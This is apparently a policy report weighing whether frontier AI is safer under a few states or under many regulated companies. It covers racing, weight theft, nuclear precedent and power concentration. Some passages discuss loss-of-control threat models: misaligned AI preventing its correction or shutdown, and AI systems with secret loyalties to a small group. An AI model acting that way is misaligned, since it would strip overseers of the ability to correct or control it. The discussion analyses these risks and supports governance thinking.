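# Whether powerful AI is safer in the hands of a few states or of many companies

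## The question, the actors and the dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. At the end of 2026, private companies do nearly all of that work. Many people who follow it closely, including several who run the companies, think it could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about whose control would make that less likely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the state to take it from the "oligarchs" who own it. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as the latest of the calls for political control that every technological revolution prompts.

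People often treat two separate questions in this dispute as one. The first is whether catastrophe is less likely if a few states hold the most powerful AI systems than if many rich companies do. The second is which kind of actor can more easily agree on safety and keep to the agreement. Answering one does not settle the other, since two governments might keep a treaty faithfully and still do terrible things with the systems it lets them hold.

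In this report, a holder is whoever decides how to train, secure and use a frontier system, whether or not they own it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and whoever copies them has the system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but the US government uses the term more broadly. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general. On the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, officials now apply it even to school lessons.

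### Who builds frontier AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and five together with universities, while academia produced one by itself. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea five. The web edition of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, almost the same ratio. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not complete, and a company can release many models without any of them being the best in the world.

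Computing power is probably a better guide to who can work at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power used by five leading American developers at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The error bars are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

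Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. At least twenty organisations released a notable model in 2025, but only a handful could train one at the largest scale. The industry therefore looks more concentrated when measured by who makes the chips or owns the computing power than by who releases models.

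Chinese developers trail American ones far more in AI revenue and chips than in model performance. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7% in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. It also includes an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

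No government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom knew of none, national or international, when he wrote *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* in mid-2025, and nothing made public since has changed that. The nearest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, which people have compared to the Manhattan Project. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts the commitments of some 15 federal agencies at more than $5 billion. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, partly as access to their own models. By comparison, OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026. The mission's director, Darío Gil, says that a lack of funds limits it, and both chambers of Congress have rejected a White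 House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. So the federal government looks more like a partner and customer of the frontier companies than a rival. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, coordinates policy and has 120 days to report on risks. Published accounts of its work don't mention building models.

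Other governments have backed models too, such as Falcon in the United Arab Emirates and SEA-LION in Singapore, but Stanford HAI judges that their footprint is limited. The Chinese state's role is harder to determine. China had 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers by 2025, about twice as many as any other region, but private clusters account for most large-scale capacity worldwide. For China, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the chips that suppliers sold to companies there, so it doesn't show how many the state owns, and it leaves out smuggled chips. A secret state project of frontier size is possible but unlikely, because it would need hardware in quantities that are difficult to hide.

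Governments can steer these companies without owning them. Bostrom describes how Washington already does this with defence contractors. As their main customer, it can set terms. It also grants security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners, and posts its own staff at their plants. Under the Defense Production Act it can force a company to disclose capabilities and fill government orders first, and a federal committee can block foreign investors. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) adds subsidies, export controls, the allocation of public computing power, and equity stakes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Governments can also prosecute. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, explains that the Justice Department announced a task force in November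 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Kalash thinks that nationalization by such means, often called soft nationalization, has already begun. The state gains control step by step while ownership stays private.

### Number and kind

"A few states" and "many companies" differ in both the number of holders and the kind of holder. Number and kind can vary separately, and other technologies provide an example of each combination.

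| | Few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| States | Nuclear weapons, which nine states possess | Antipersonnel landmines, which more than 50 states have produced |
| Firms | Advanced American combat aircraft, which a few contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing build | Steamboats on American rivers before Congress tightened inspection in 1852, which many small owners ran |

Even if nuclear states have looked after their warheads better than steamboat owners looked after their boilers, the reason could be that there are few nuclear powers, that they are states, or something about warheads. Learning how the number of actors affects safety requires comparing states with states or firms with firms, while learning whether states are safer than firms requires comparing roughly equal numbers of each.

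At the end of 2026, frontier AI is closer to being held by a few firms than by many. Below the frontier, the number of holders grows quickly because some developers publish their model weights, and everyone who downloads them becomes a holder, free to decide how to use the system. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. By the measure in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Capabilities that only a few firms hold can therefore spread to a great many holders within months, though by then the frontier has moved on.

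The row for firms also needs a correction, because every AI company has its headquarters, staff and data centres on some state's territory and under its laws. Similarly, Lockheed Martin builds fighter aircraft, but the US government decides which countries may buy them. The alternative to "a few states" is therefore "many firms under a few states". In that arrangement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, researchers and investors, while the US and China compete for military and economic advantage. The US government opens its AI website by announcing a race for super intelligence and its intention to win.

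If the US government took over the American AI companies, it would end the race between them but not the race with China, which it might intensify. Bostrom argues that rival powers would have stronger reasons to build their own AGI if the US ran a Manhattan Project than if AGI were being developed by a company in which they could buy shares. A law that slowed every American developer equally would also ease the commercial race, but it would not bind developers in China. Researchers use formal models to try to estimate how much danger each race adds.

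### What "safer" has to cover

At least four different things could go catastrophically wrong, and an arrangement that lowers the chance of one can raise the chance of another.

The danger that AI researchers discuss most is loss of control. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a misaligned system that is capable enough might prevent people from correcting it or switching it off. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned in late November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Publishing model weights can reduce the danger of losing control, because independent researchers can then look for misalignment that the developer missed, but it also makes the system available to criminals.

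One danger is misuse, which can follow theft or deliberate release of a model's weights. An outsider obtains the weights, removes the safeguards the developer trained in, and uses the system to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. A government could make theft much harder by moving all frontier work to a guarded military site. Rival governments would then be unable to see most of the work there, and might prepare for the worst.

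War between major powers is a danger even if every AI system does exactly what its holder wants. Bostrom notes that AGI could help with military planning, weapons research and cyber operations, and that a large enough gap in economic growth would probably turn into a gap in military power. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a motive to sabotage the leader or to strike before the gap opens. The United States and China could reduce this risk by agreeing to share frontier AI between themselves and shut everyone else out, but their two leaderships would then hold capabilities that no third party could match.

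The last danger is that whoever holds powerful AI uses it to seize power. Someone who controls a system that can do the work of analysts, police and soldiers needs far fewer people to cooperate in a coup, and the resulting regime may be very hard to remove. That could be a government, a faction inside one, or a company. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that AI in the hands of authoritarian governments terrifies him and that AI companies are "the next tier of risk", which he admitted was awkward for someone in his job to say (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Keeping several companies at the frontier makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it also weakens each company's restraint. Bostrom points out that a firm that forgoes a harmful product may leave the profit to a competitor. A firm that would like to spend another three months testing for misalignment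 faces the same pressure, so competition raises the risk of losing control of AI.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which arrangement is safer, because they fear different things. Someone who worries mainly about misaligned systems has a reason to want few actors to hold powerful AI, while someone who worries mainly about tyranny has a reason to want more.

### The three tasks of coordination

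Holders can lower several of these dangers together by accepting common limits. In a pacing agreement, for example, developers jointly slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The parties to any such agreement need to reach it and to have a way of checking that the others are keeping it (verification), and somebody has to enforce it against a party that cheats.

The American companies showed in the autumn of 2026 how different these tasks can be. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for oversight and a slower pace, and Altman agreed within hours. The leading companies reached an agreement of some kind in less than three weeks, signing a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

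Compliance checks are slower to arrive. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. Enforcement hardly exists. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, the article that Ya Libnan reprinted found "no new laws, no real enforcement". Amodei had concluded that only a legal mandate could make every company comply.

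A government can enforce an agreement between companies by fining them, blocking a release or sending someone to prison, so a weak agreement can become a strong one if a legislature backs it, though only within that legislature's borders. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between governments. If one government cheats, the others can complain, impose sanctions, withdraw or threaten force, but they have to notice the cheating first.

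## The case for control by a few states

The case for putting frontier AI in the hands of a few states has five premises. They come from several people's arguments, and few advocates defend all five.

1. AI this powerful will decide which countries are secure, so it cannot stay a private matter.
2. Only a state can forbid others to build it, protect model weights from foreign intelligence services and order a halt.
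3. Fewer independent deciders means fewer chances that one of them is reckless.
4. A state need not cut safety work to please investors.
5. The major powers have held nuclear weapons without using them in war since 1945.

Most of these claims can be tested against evidence, including whether foreign spies have got into AI companies, whether state projects cut fewer corners than private ones, and whether nuclear weapons have gone unused. The claim about the number of decision-makers is partly arithmetic, but it also assumes that a government would be about as careful as the companies it replaced, and evidence can bear on that too. The claim about national security combines a forecast that AI will upset the military balance with a judgement about who ought to command something so powerful, and evidence won't settle that judgement.

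### Who wants state control, and what for

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known version of this case. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then launched an AGI investment fund alongside a 165-page series of essays. In *IV. The Project*, part of that *Situational Awareness* series, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

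He expects the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalization, and he would leave civilian uses to private firms after the most dangerous period. The aim is to beat China and other authoritarian powers. Once ahead, the United States and its allies would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology.

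Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that the government will step in, whether or not that turns out well. So far it has done much less than he predicted. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of the deadlines are still a year or more away.

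Ackerman argues that the companies' own claims about national security justify taking control of AI from their owners. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars at Thanksgiving 2025, he wrote that if AI really is vital to security, it is "too important to be kept in the hands of the 0.00001 Percent". He expected the AI boom to end in a crash and a request for a bailout, at which point the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control at prices just short of confiscation. By November 2026, he thought the owners should get nothing, which he calls a question of sovereignty in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026).

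Ackerman's case has less legal support than he would like. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and the next year Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hopes that Congress will restore the power, or that the Court will abandon the precedent under pressure. His case does not depend on AI being as dangerous as its makers claim. In his October 2026 column, he wonders whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and suggests they may be doing both.

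Sam Altman has been far more tentative. According to Futurism, he said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. He was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon at about that time. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) traces his view to a belief that elected governments should outrank unelected companies. He wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. His deference has limits, since he also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal.

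These aims would lead to different institutions. Aschenbrenner would keep the companies as contractors and work at wartime speed, while Ackerman would expropriate them and hopes to convert military and surveillance technology to civilian use. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) opposes all such plans. It argues that the right calls government control national security and the left calls it democracy, but that Washington gets shares, board seats and vetoes either way.

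Some demands for state control would not limit AI to a few holders. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Italy's Five Star Movement wants state-run AI in order to free public institutions from Big Tech's influence. If every country of Italy's size did the same, there would be dozens of state projects. Aschenbrenner, Ackerman and Altman discuss control by the US government, with allies in Aschenbrenner's case. None of them proposes that the US and China hold the technology jointly, so the case for *a few* rival states relies heavily on the nuclear record.

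### National security and the chain of command

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He compares leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He is just as worried that a chief executive with a superintelligent system might be able to overthrow the US government. The executive would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them.

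Defence officials already dislike depending on a company that sets conditions. Anthropic refused to sign a Pentagon contract unless the military promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous killer robots or mass surveillance of Americans. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defence, as saying the department was "dependent on this one provider who wants to insert their policy preferences". The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat, and the company sued.

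Opponents of state control see that dispute as a reason to keep AI private. A company asked for limits on how the government could use its models, and the government retaliated. If the state had owned the models, no outside supplier could have refused. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warns in Fortune (2026) that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and that the government could use a central AI to rewrite history and put Americans under mass surveillance. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls centralized control of AI the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), because people will get nearly everything they read through AI. His objection also applies to a corporate monopoly.

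Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to. He argues that courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it. These restraints have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies failed the first time they were tested. He adds that nobody gives companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's arsenal in check.

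This is a good argument against relying on chief executives, but it is weaker as a defence of governments. Generals can block an illegal order only if the president needs them to carry it out, and a president who could give the order to AI systems would not need them.

### What only states can do

States have a clear advantage in prohibition, because no company can make it a crime for another to train a model. Outside the United States, Aschenbrenner would use both agreement and force, offering benefits to countries that hold back and using superintelligence to thwart Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups.

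It is harder to say whether states or companies would protect model weights better. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not keep them safe if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. He wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure rooms and government protection of the data centres. In June 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

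Others think spies are already inside the labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes every American frontier lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". After the November 2026 midterm elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it was entirely possible the Chinese government was stealing model weights from American companies. If so, the Chinese government has more access to the models than the American government does.

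These are estimates of how likely theft is, though, not accounts of a particular theft, and they cover only companies. Showing that a state would do better would require comparing companies with government laboratories that guarded something equally valuable, such as the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated.

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a state can stop access to an AI model. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the letter required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, customers could no longer use one of Anthropic's most capable models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic disabled both models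 for everyone, and calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The company restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

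The government stopped people using two frontier models without owning the company that made them, but use is easier to observe than training inside a data centre. Legislators are now seeking more control over what happens inside the companies. In November 2026, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies secure their weights before they train anything more powerful. The special powers of states are therefore a reason for strong government authority over AI companies, but they do not by themselves show that a government should run AI development.

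Aschenbrenner argues that regulation would be too slow. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and make a decade's progress in about a year. He imagines a moment when safety measurements are ambiguous, researchers want to delay the next training run by three months, and intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compares deciding what to do then to fighting a war, and thinks it needs a chain of command. Someone who expects slower progress can accept everything he says about the powers of states and still prefer regulation.

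Officials may also lack the skill to make such decisions well. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this, writing "I'm not confident that a government project would be competent". After Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 research grant. An American committee later ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner still thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to praying for the best. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, a column from July 2026, also doubts that the government has a better solution to the safety risks than the companies have.

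One reply is that a merged project would bring in the companies' researchers, so officials would not have to supply the expertise themselves. Another is that public bodies have managed large technical enterprises before. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for government factories and a dam on the Tennessee River, and that the Tennessee Valley Authority later expanded public control of the region's power. This precedent is of limited help because engineers already knew how to build dams. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If he is right, bringing in the companies' researchers would not give a government that knowledge.

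### Fewer deciders

One argument for control by a few states is that the fewer holders of powerful AI there are, the less likely it is that any of them will act recklessly. Suppose each of *n* holders has the same probability *p* of doing something reckless, independently of the others. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, if *p* is 5%, this probability is about 40% for ten companies and just under 10% for two governments.

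Aschenbrenner adds that a merged project could be more careful. Competing companies would have to coordinate to slow down, whereas a single project with a clear lead over China could use part of that lead for safety work. If the lead is about the six to seven months by which GLM-5.3 trailed on cyber tasks, the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example would use up roughly half of it. If China steals the weights, there may be no lead left, so he considers security alone a sufficient reason for a government project.

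But *p* may change when governments replace companies. A company that loses the race loses money and perhaps its independence, but a government may believe its country's survival is at stake. In the example, two governments would be as dangerous as the ten companies if each government had a 23% chance of being reckless, about four and a half times a company's chance. Aschenbrenner's project would put the American economy on a wartime footing to build AGI fast, which seems unlikely to keep *p* low.

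A defender of control by a few states can answer that the United States and China are already racing. To judge whether Beijing would speed up in response to an American government project, we need evidence on how rivals behave when they have more or fewer competitors. We can't judge it by counting how many states or companies hold powerful AI.

### Investors and other reasons to hurry

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as attempts to escape market pressure. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that the founders of both labs feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and presented their own labs as the trustworthy ones. In their view, both have since become corporate giants "zealously guarding future investor value rather than the public interest". Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic went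 public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

Ackerman sees the same pressure in Anthropic's lobbying. He says the company is promoting a draft bill under which regulators should block a model only if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing at least $1 billion of damage. His summary is hostile, but it points to a real conflict of interest, since a company would be helping to write the rules on when it may sell its product.

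Commercial motives can also favour caution. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in 2026 to limit its own liability, which gave others time to patch security flaws the model had exposed. A state is usually much harder to sue, so liability would give it less reason to wait. Il Foglio reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects AI companies have begun to talk about government intervention because they want to shift their legal liabilities.

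States also have reasons to hurry. President Trump stresses winning the race against China, and Wiblin describes him as strongly opposed to slowing frontier AI development or to any binding regulation. If his government owned the AI companies, their researchers would no longer have to satisfy shareholders, but they would be working for a president who wants speed.

Voters, however, can replace a president but not Anthropic's shareholders. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In the midterms the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, partly because of a backlash over AI. But Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Public opinion can change a government's motives, but perhaps too slowly if AI advances at the pace Aschenbrenner expects.

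Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that companies designed AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that nationalization would not change that. The article is mainly about work, but its argument also applies to safety, because a public owner that wanted the same capabilities as soon as possible would take most of the same risks.

### The nuclear precedent

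Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since August 1945. Aschenbrenner bases his confidence on how the United States has controlled its own arsenal, and says that only one chain of command and set of institutions has proved up to the task. The long record of restraint between rivals matters more for an arrangement with several states, because it suggests that hostile governments can hold something catastrophic for decades without using it against each other.

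The start of the nuclear age is less reassuring. The United States dropped two atomic bombs within four weeks of its first test, when no other country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Aschenbrenner's plan is to build the same kind of lead in AI.

The people who planned for nuclear war were not necessarily cautious, even though decades passed without one. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* describes how Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist, calculated that a war with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans and assured readers that most survivors could still lead normal and happy lives. A defender of state control can fairly reply that planning a war is different from starting one.

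Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, goes further and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that a government can keep a warhead safe by leaving it in storage, but it gets no benefit from an AI system unless it uses it. Two governments might refrain from attacking each other with AI for decades and still lose control of the systems they use every day.

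## The case for many companies under law

Several writers who take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously would leave frontier AI with private companies and have governments write and enforce the rules. They accept that only a state can forbid and punish, but they think a government does this better when it doesn't own the company it regulates. They also think a power grab is harder when several organisations have to cooperate in it. Free-market writers oppose state ownership too, mostly to protect growth and free speech, but they want far less law.

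Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note, considers whether to centralize Western AGI development. By "centralizing" they mean merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leading one, and by "Western" they mostly mean American. In a discussion of the note on the forum LessWrong, they explained that an industry is centralized only if a single project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Several companies that needed a regulator's permission for each training run would still count as several projects.

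### Racing at home

A merger would remove most of the commercial race within the United States. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain would be large, because they compare a merger with several companies under good regulation. For example, a public body might have to approve any training run that would produce a much more capable model, so a company would gain less by skipping tests. They admit that good regulation is difficult, especially in such a new field, and that their case is weaker if regulation fails.

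One LessWrong reader objected that, even if nobody races, more projects mean more chances of building a misaligned system. The reader added that attack is easier than defence. If so, a company that builds a safe system three months before a rival builds a dangerous one does little to make anyone safer.

Davidson answered that one responsible company might save the rest by finding and sharing a way to align powerful systems, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. Suppose, for illustration, that each project independently has a 40% chance of building a safe system. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is only about 1%. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single safe system can protect everyone from the unsafe ones, but much worse if a single unsafe system is enough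 for a catastrophe.

In a December 2024 note, Davidson thought the good project would matter more for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. Some of those years have already passed. The reader was less hopeful, mainly because a company that shared its alignment method would give valuable secrets to its competitors.

### The race with China

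According to Hadshar and Davidson, how hard the US races depends mainly on the size of its lead, since a country that is far ahead has time to stop and test. Merging the American developers into one project could lengthen the lead by pooling their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together use 3.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. But some of that computing power serves customers, and the merged project would have to keep serving them or close products that people rely on.

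A government takeover of American AI development could also shrink the US lead over China. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the US. A larger American bureaucracy might slow research and try fewer ideas. Beijing might hold the US back by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. Even if the lead grew, the US might not use it to pause, because a government that had taken over the industry to beat China would find pausing politically difficult.

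Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also worries about provoking China. In a paper quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025), he and his co-authors warn that such a project "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions".

John Wentworth, another commenter on LessWrong, thought the note had missed the most important effect of a merger, that it would slow progress enormously. Commenters then discussed nuclear fusion as a precedent. According to one account, many small projects in the 1960s were learning quickly until funding went to a single expensive reactor design, and progress then became very slow. According to another, progress in fusion depended on better magnets and electronics, and the field centralized because the problem was so hard.

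If Wentworth is right, a merger would leave more time for alignment research but would also shrink the lead over China. The extra time would help most if China were far behind or willing to slow down too. A single project would also be easier to stop, as one author agreed, because fewer people would need convincing.

### Protecting the weights

A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. A reader of *Should there be just one western AGI project* illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a merged project. If the thief divided the same effort between three companies and had a 33% chance against each, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. By the same formula, the three companies together would be as safe as the merged project only if each kept its own risk to about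 21%. Security also varies between companies, so a thief can target the one with the weakest defenses.

The authors replied that companies need enough security to meet the danger, even if it is weaker than a single project's. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard, either by providing the security itself or by requiring the companies to pay for it.

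Hadshar and Davidson also doubted that a merged project would be so easy to defend. Three companies with 100 employees each might become a project with 1,000, any of whom could leak secrets. Beijing would also learn from a merger that Washington considers AGI the most important technology, which would give Chinese intelligence a reason to try harder and sooner. They therefore think a merger would protect model weights better against less capable thieves than against China. That weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a merger, in which China is the main thief.

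### One project and everyone else

Hadshar and Davidson argue against a merger, and their deciding reason is that it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitors, so fewer outside experts could detect secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developers or some small group. The project would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president can give more attention to one project than to each of several.

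Rules could limit such a project, for example by restricting it to pre-training and safety testing and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But these rules would be government policy, and the paper asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. A company that would lose customers by withholding its best model has a reason to sell it even without a rule.

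Some of the danger would come from how power changes the people who hold it. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, argues that people and organisations behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Someone with enough power can ignore both, and their subordinates start to hide bad news. He also thinks gaining the power to take over the world wrongs everybody else even if the holder uses it kindly, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave.

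Cotton-Barratt deliberately presents only one side, and accepts that a single project might prove unavoidable or the best option available. Three projects would ease much of his concern, because they could punish one another's bad behaviour and would have to compete for customers, although they might also collude.

A private company could end up in the merged project's position. In an intelligence explosion like the one Aschenbrenner expects, the leading company might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. These remedies need a government strong enough to impose them on the most powerful company in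 the world, and every sale of weights creates another place from which they could be stolen.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad", but they are very unsure and think anyone confident of the opposite should be less confident. They expect the quality of either arrangement to matter more than the choice between them. Their best guess depends partly on putting the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. One reader pointed out that if the AI is beyond human control, it matters little who runs the project.

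Suppose a merger would cut the danger from misalignment by a fifth. For someone who puts that danger at 10%, the merger removes two percentage points of risk, which may not be worth a greater chance of dictatorship. For someone who puts it at 50%, the merger removes ten points and looks much more attractive. One objection is that a merger might not cut the danger at all, because it could make the race with China worse.

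Power over AI can still be concentrated when several companies hold it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a handful of private companies are starting to decide who can work at the frontier, citing safety. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. That would add outside experts who could check the companies' claims, but if the commons trained frontier models itself, it would also add another developer to the race.

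### Shares for the rest of the world

Bostrom wants to spread ownership of the companies much more widely. In his open global investment model, one or more AI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, while a host state, most likely the US, makes the rules. The host can block a product, halt the development of more advanced models or insist on vetting technical staff. In return it promises not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Rival governments may buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

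Bostrom hopes that Chinese officials and investors who stood to profit from an American success would have less reason to sabotage it, though he doesn't expect China to give up its own projects in exchange for American shares. The model could work with one company or several, and he doesn't favor either.

The host's promises need backing. Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries, so that Washington could not seize them all at once. He also describes a remote switch that would keep data centres running only while enough countries sent them signed messages. For example, the machines could be set to stop if any two-thirds of those countries withheld their messages. An American government that regards AI as vital to its security seems very unlikely to accept such a switch.

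The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how easily a host country can exclude foreigners. A foreign shareholder would have kept a claim on the profits but lost the use of the product. In a Lawfare article about the order, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the US would do better to regulate it at home.

Bostrom's model also includes what he calls a dual veto. A company's project would need the consent of both the company and the host government, whereas a nationalized project would need only the government's. If each independently had a 20% chance of agreeing to something terrible, both would agree only 4% of the time. In practice their decisions would be linked, since a company may want government contracts, and both may want to beat China.

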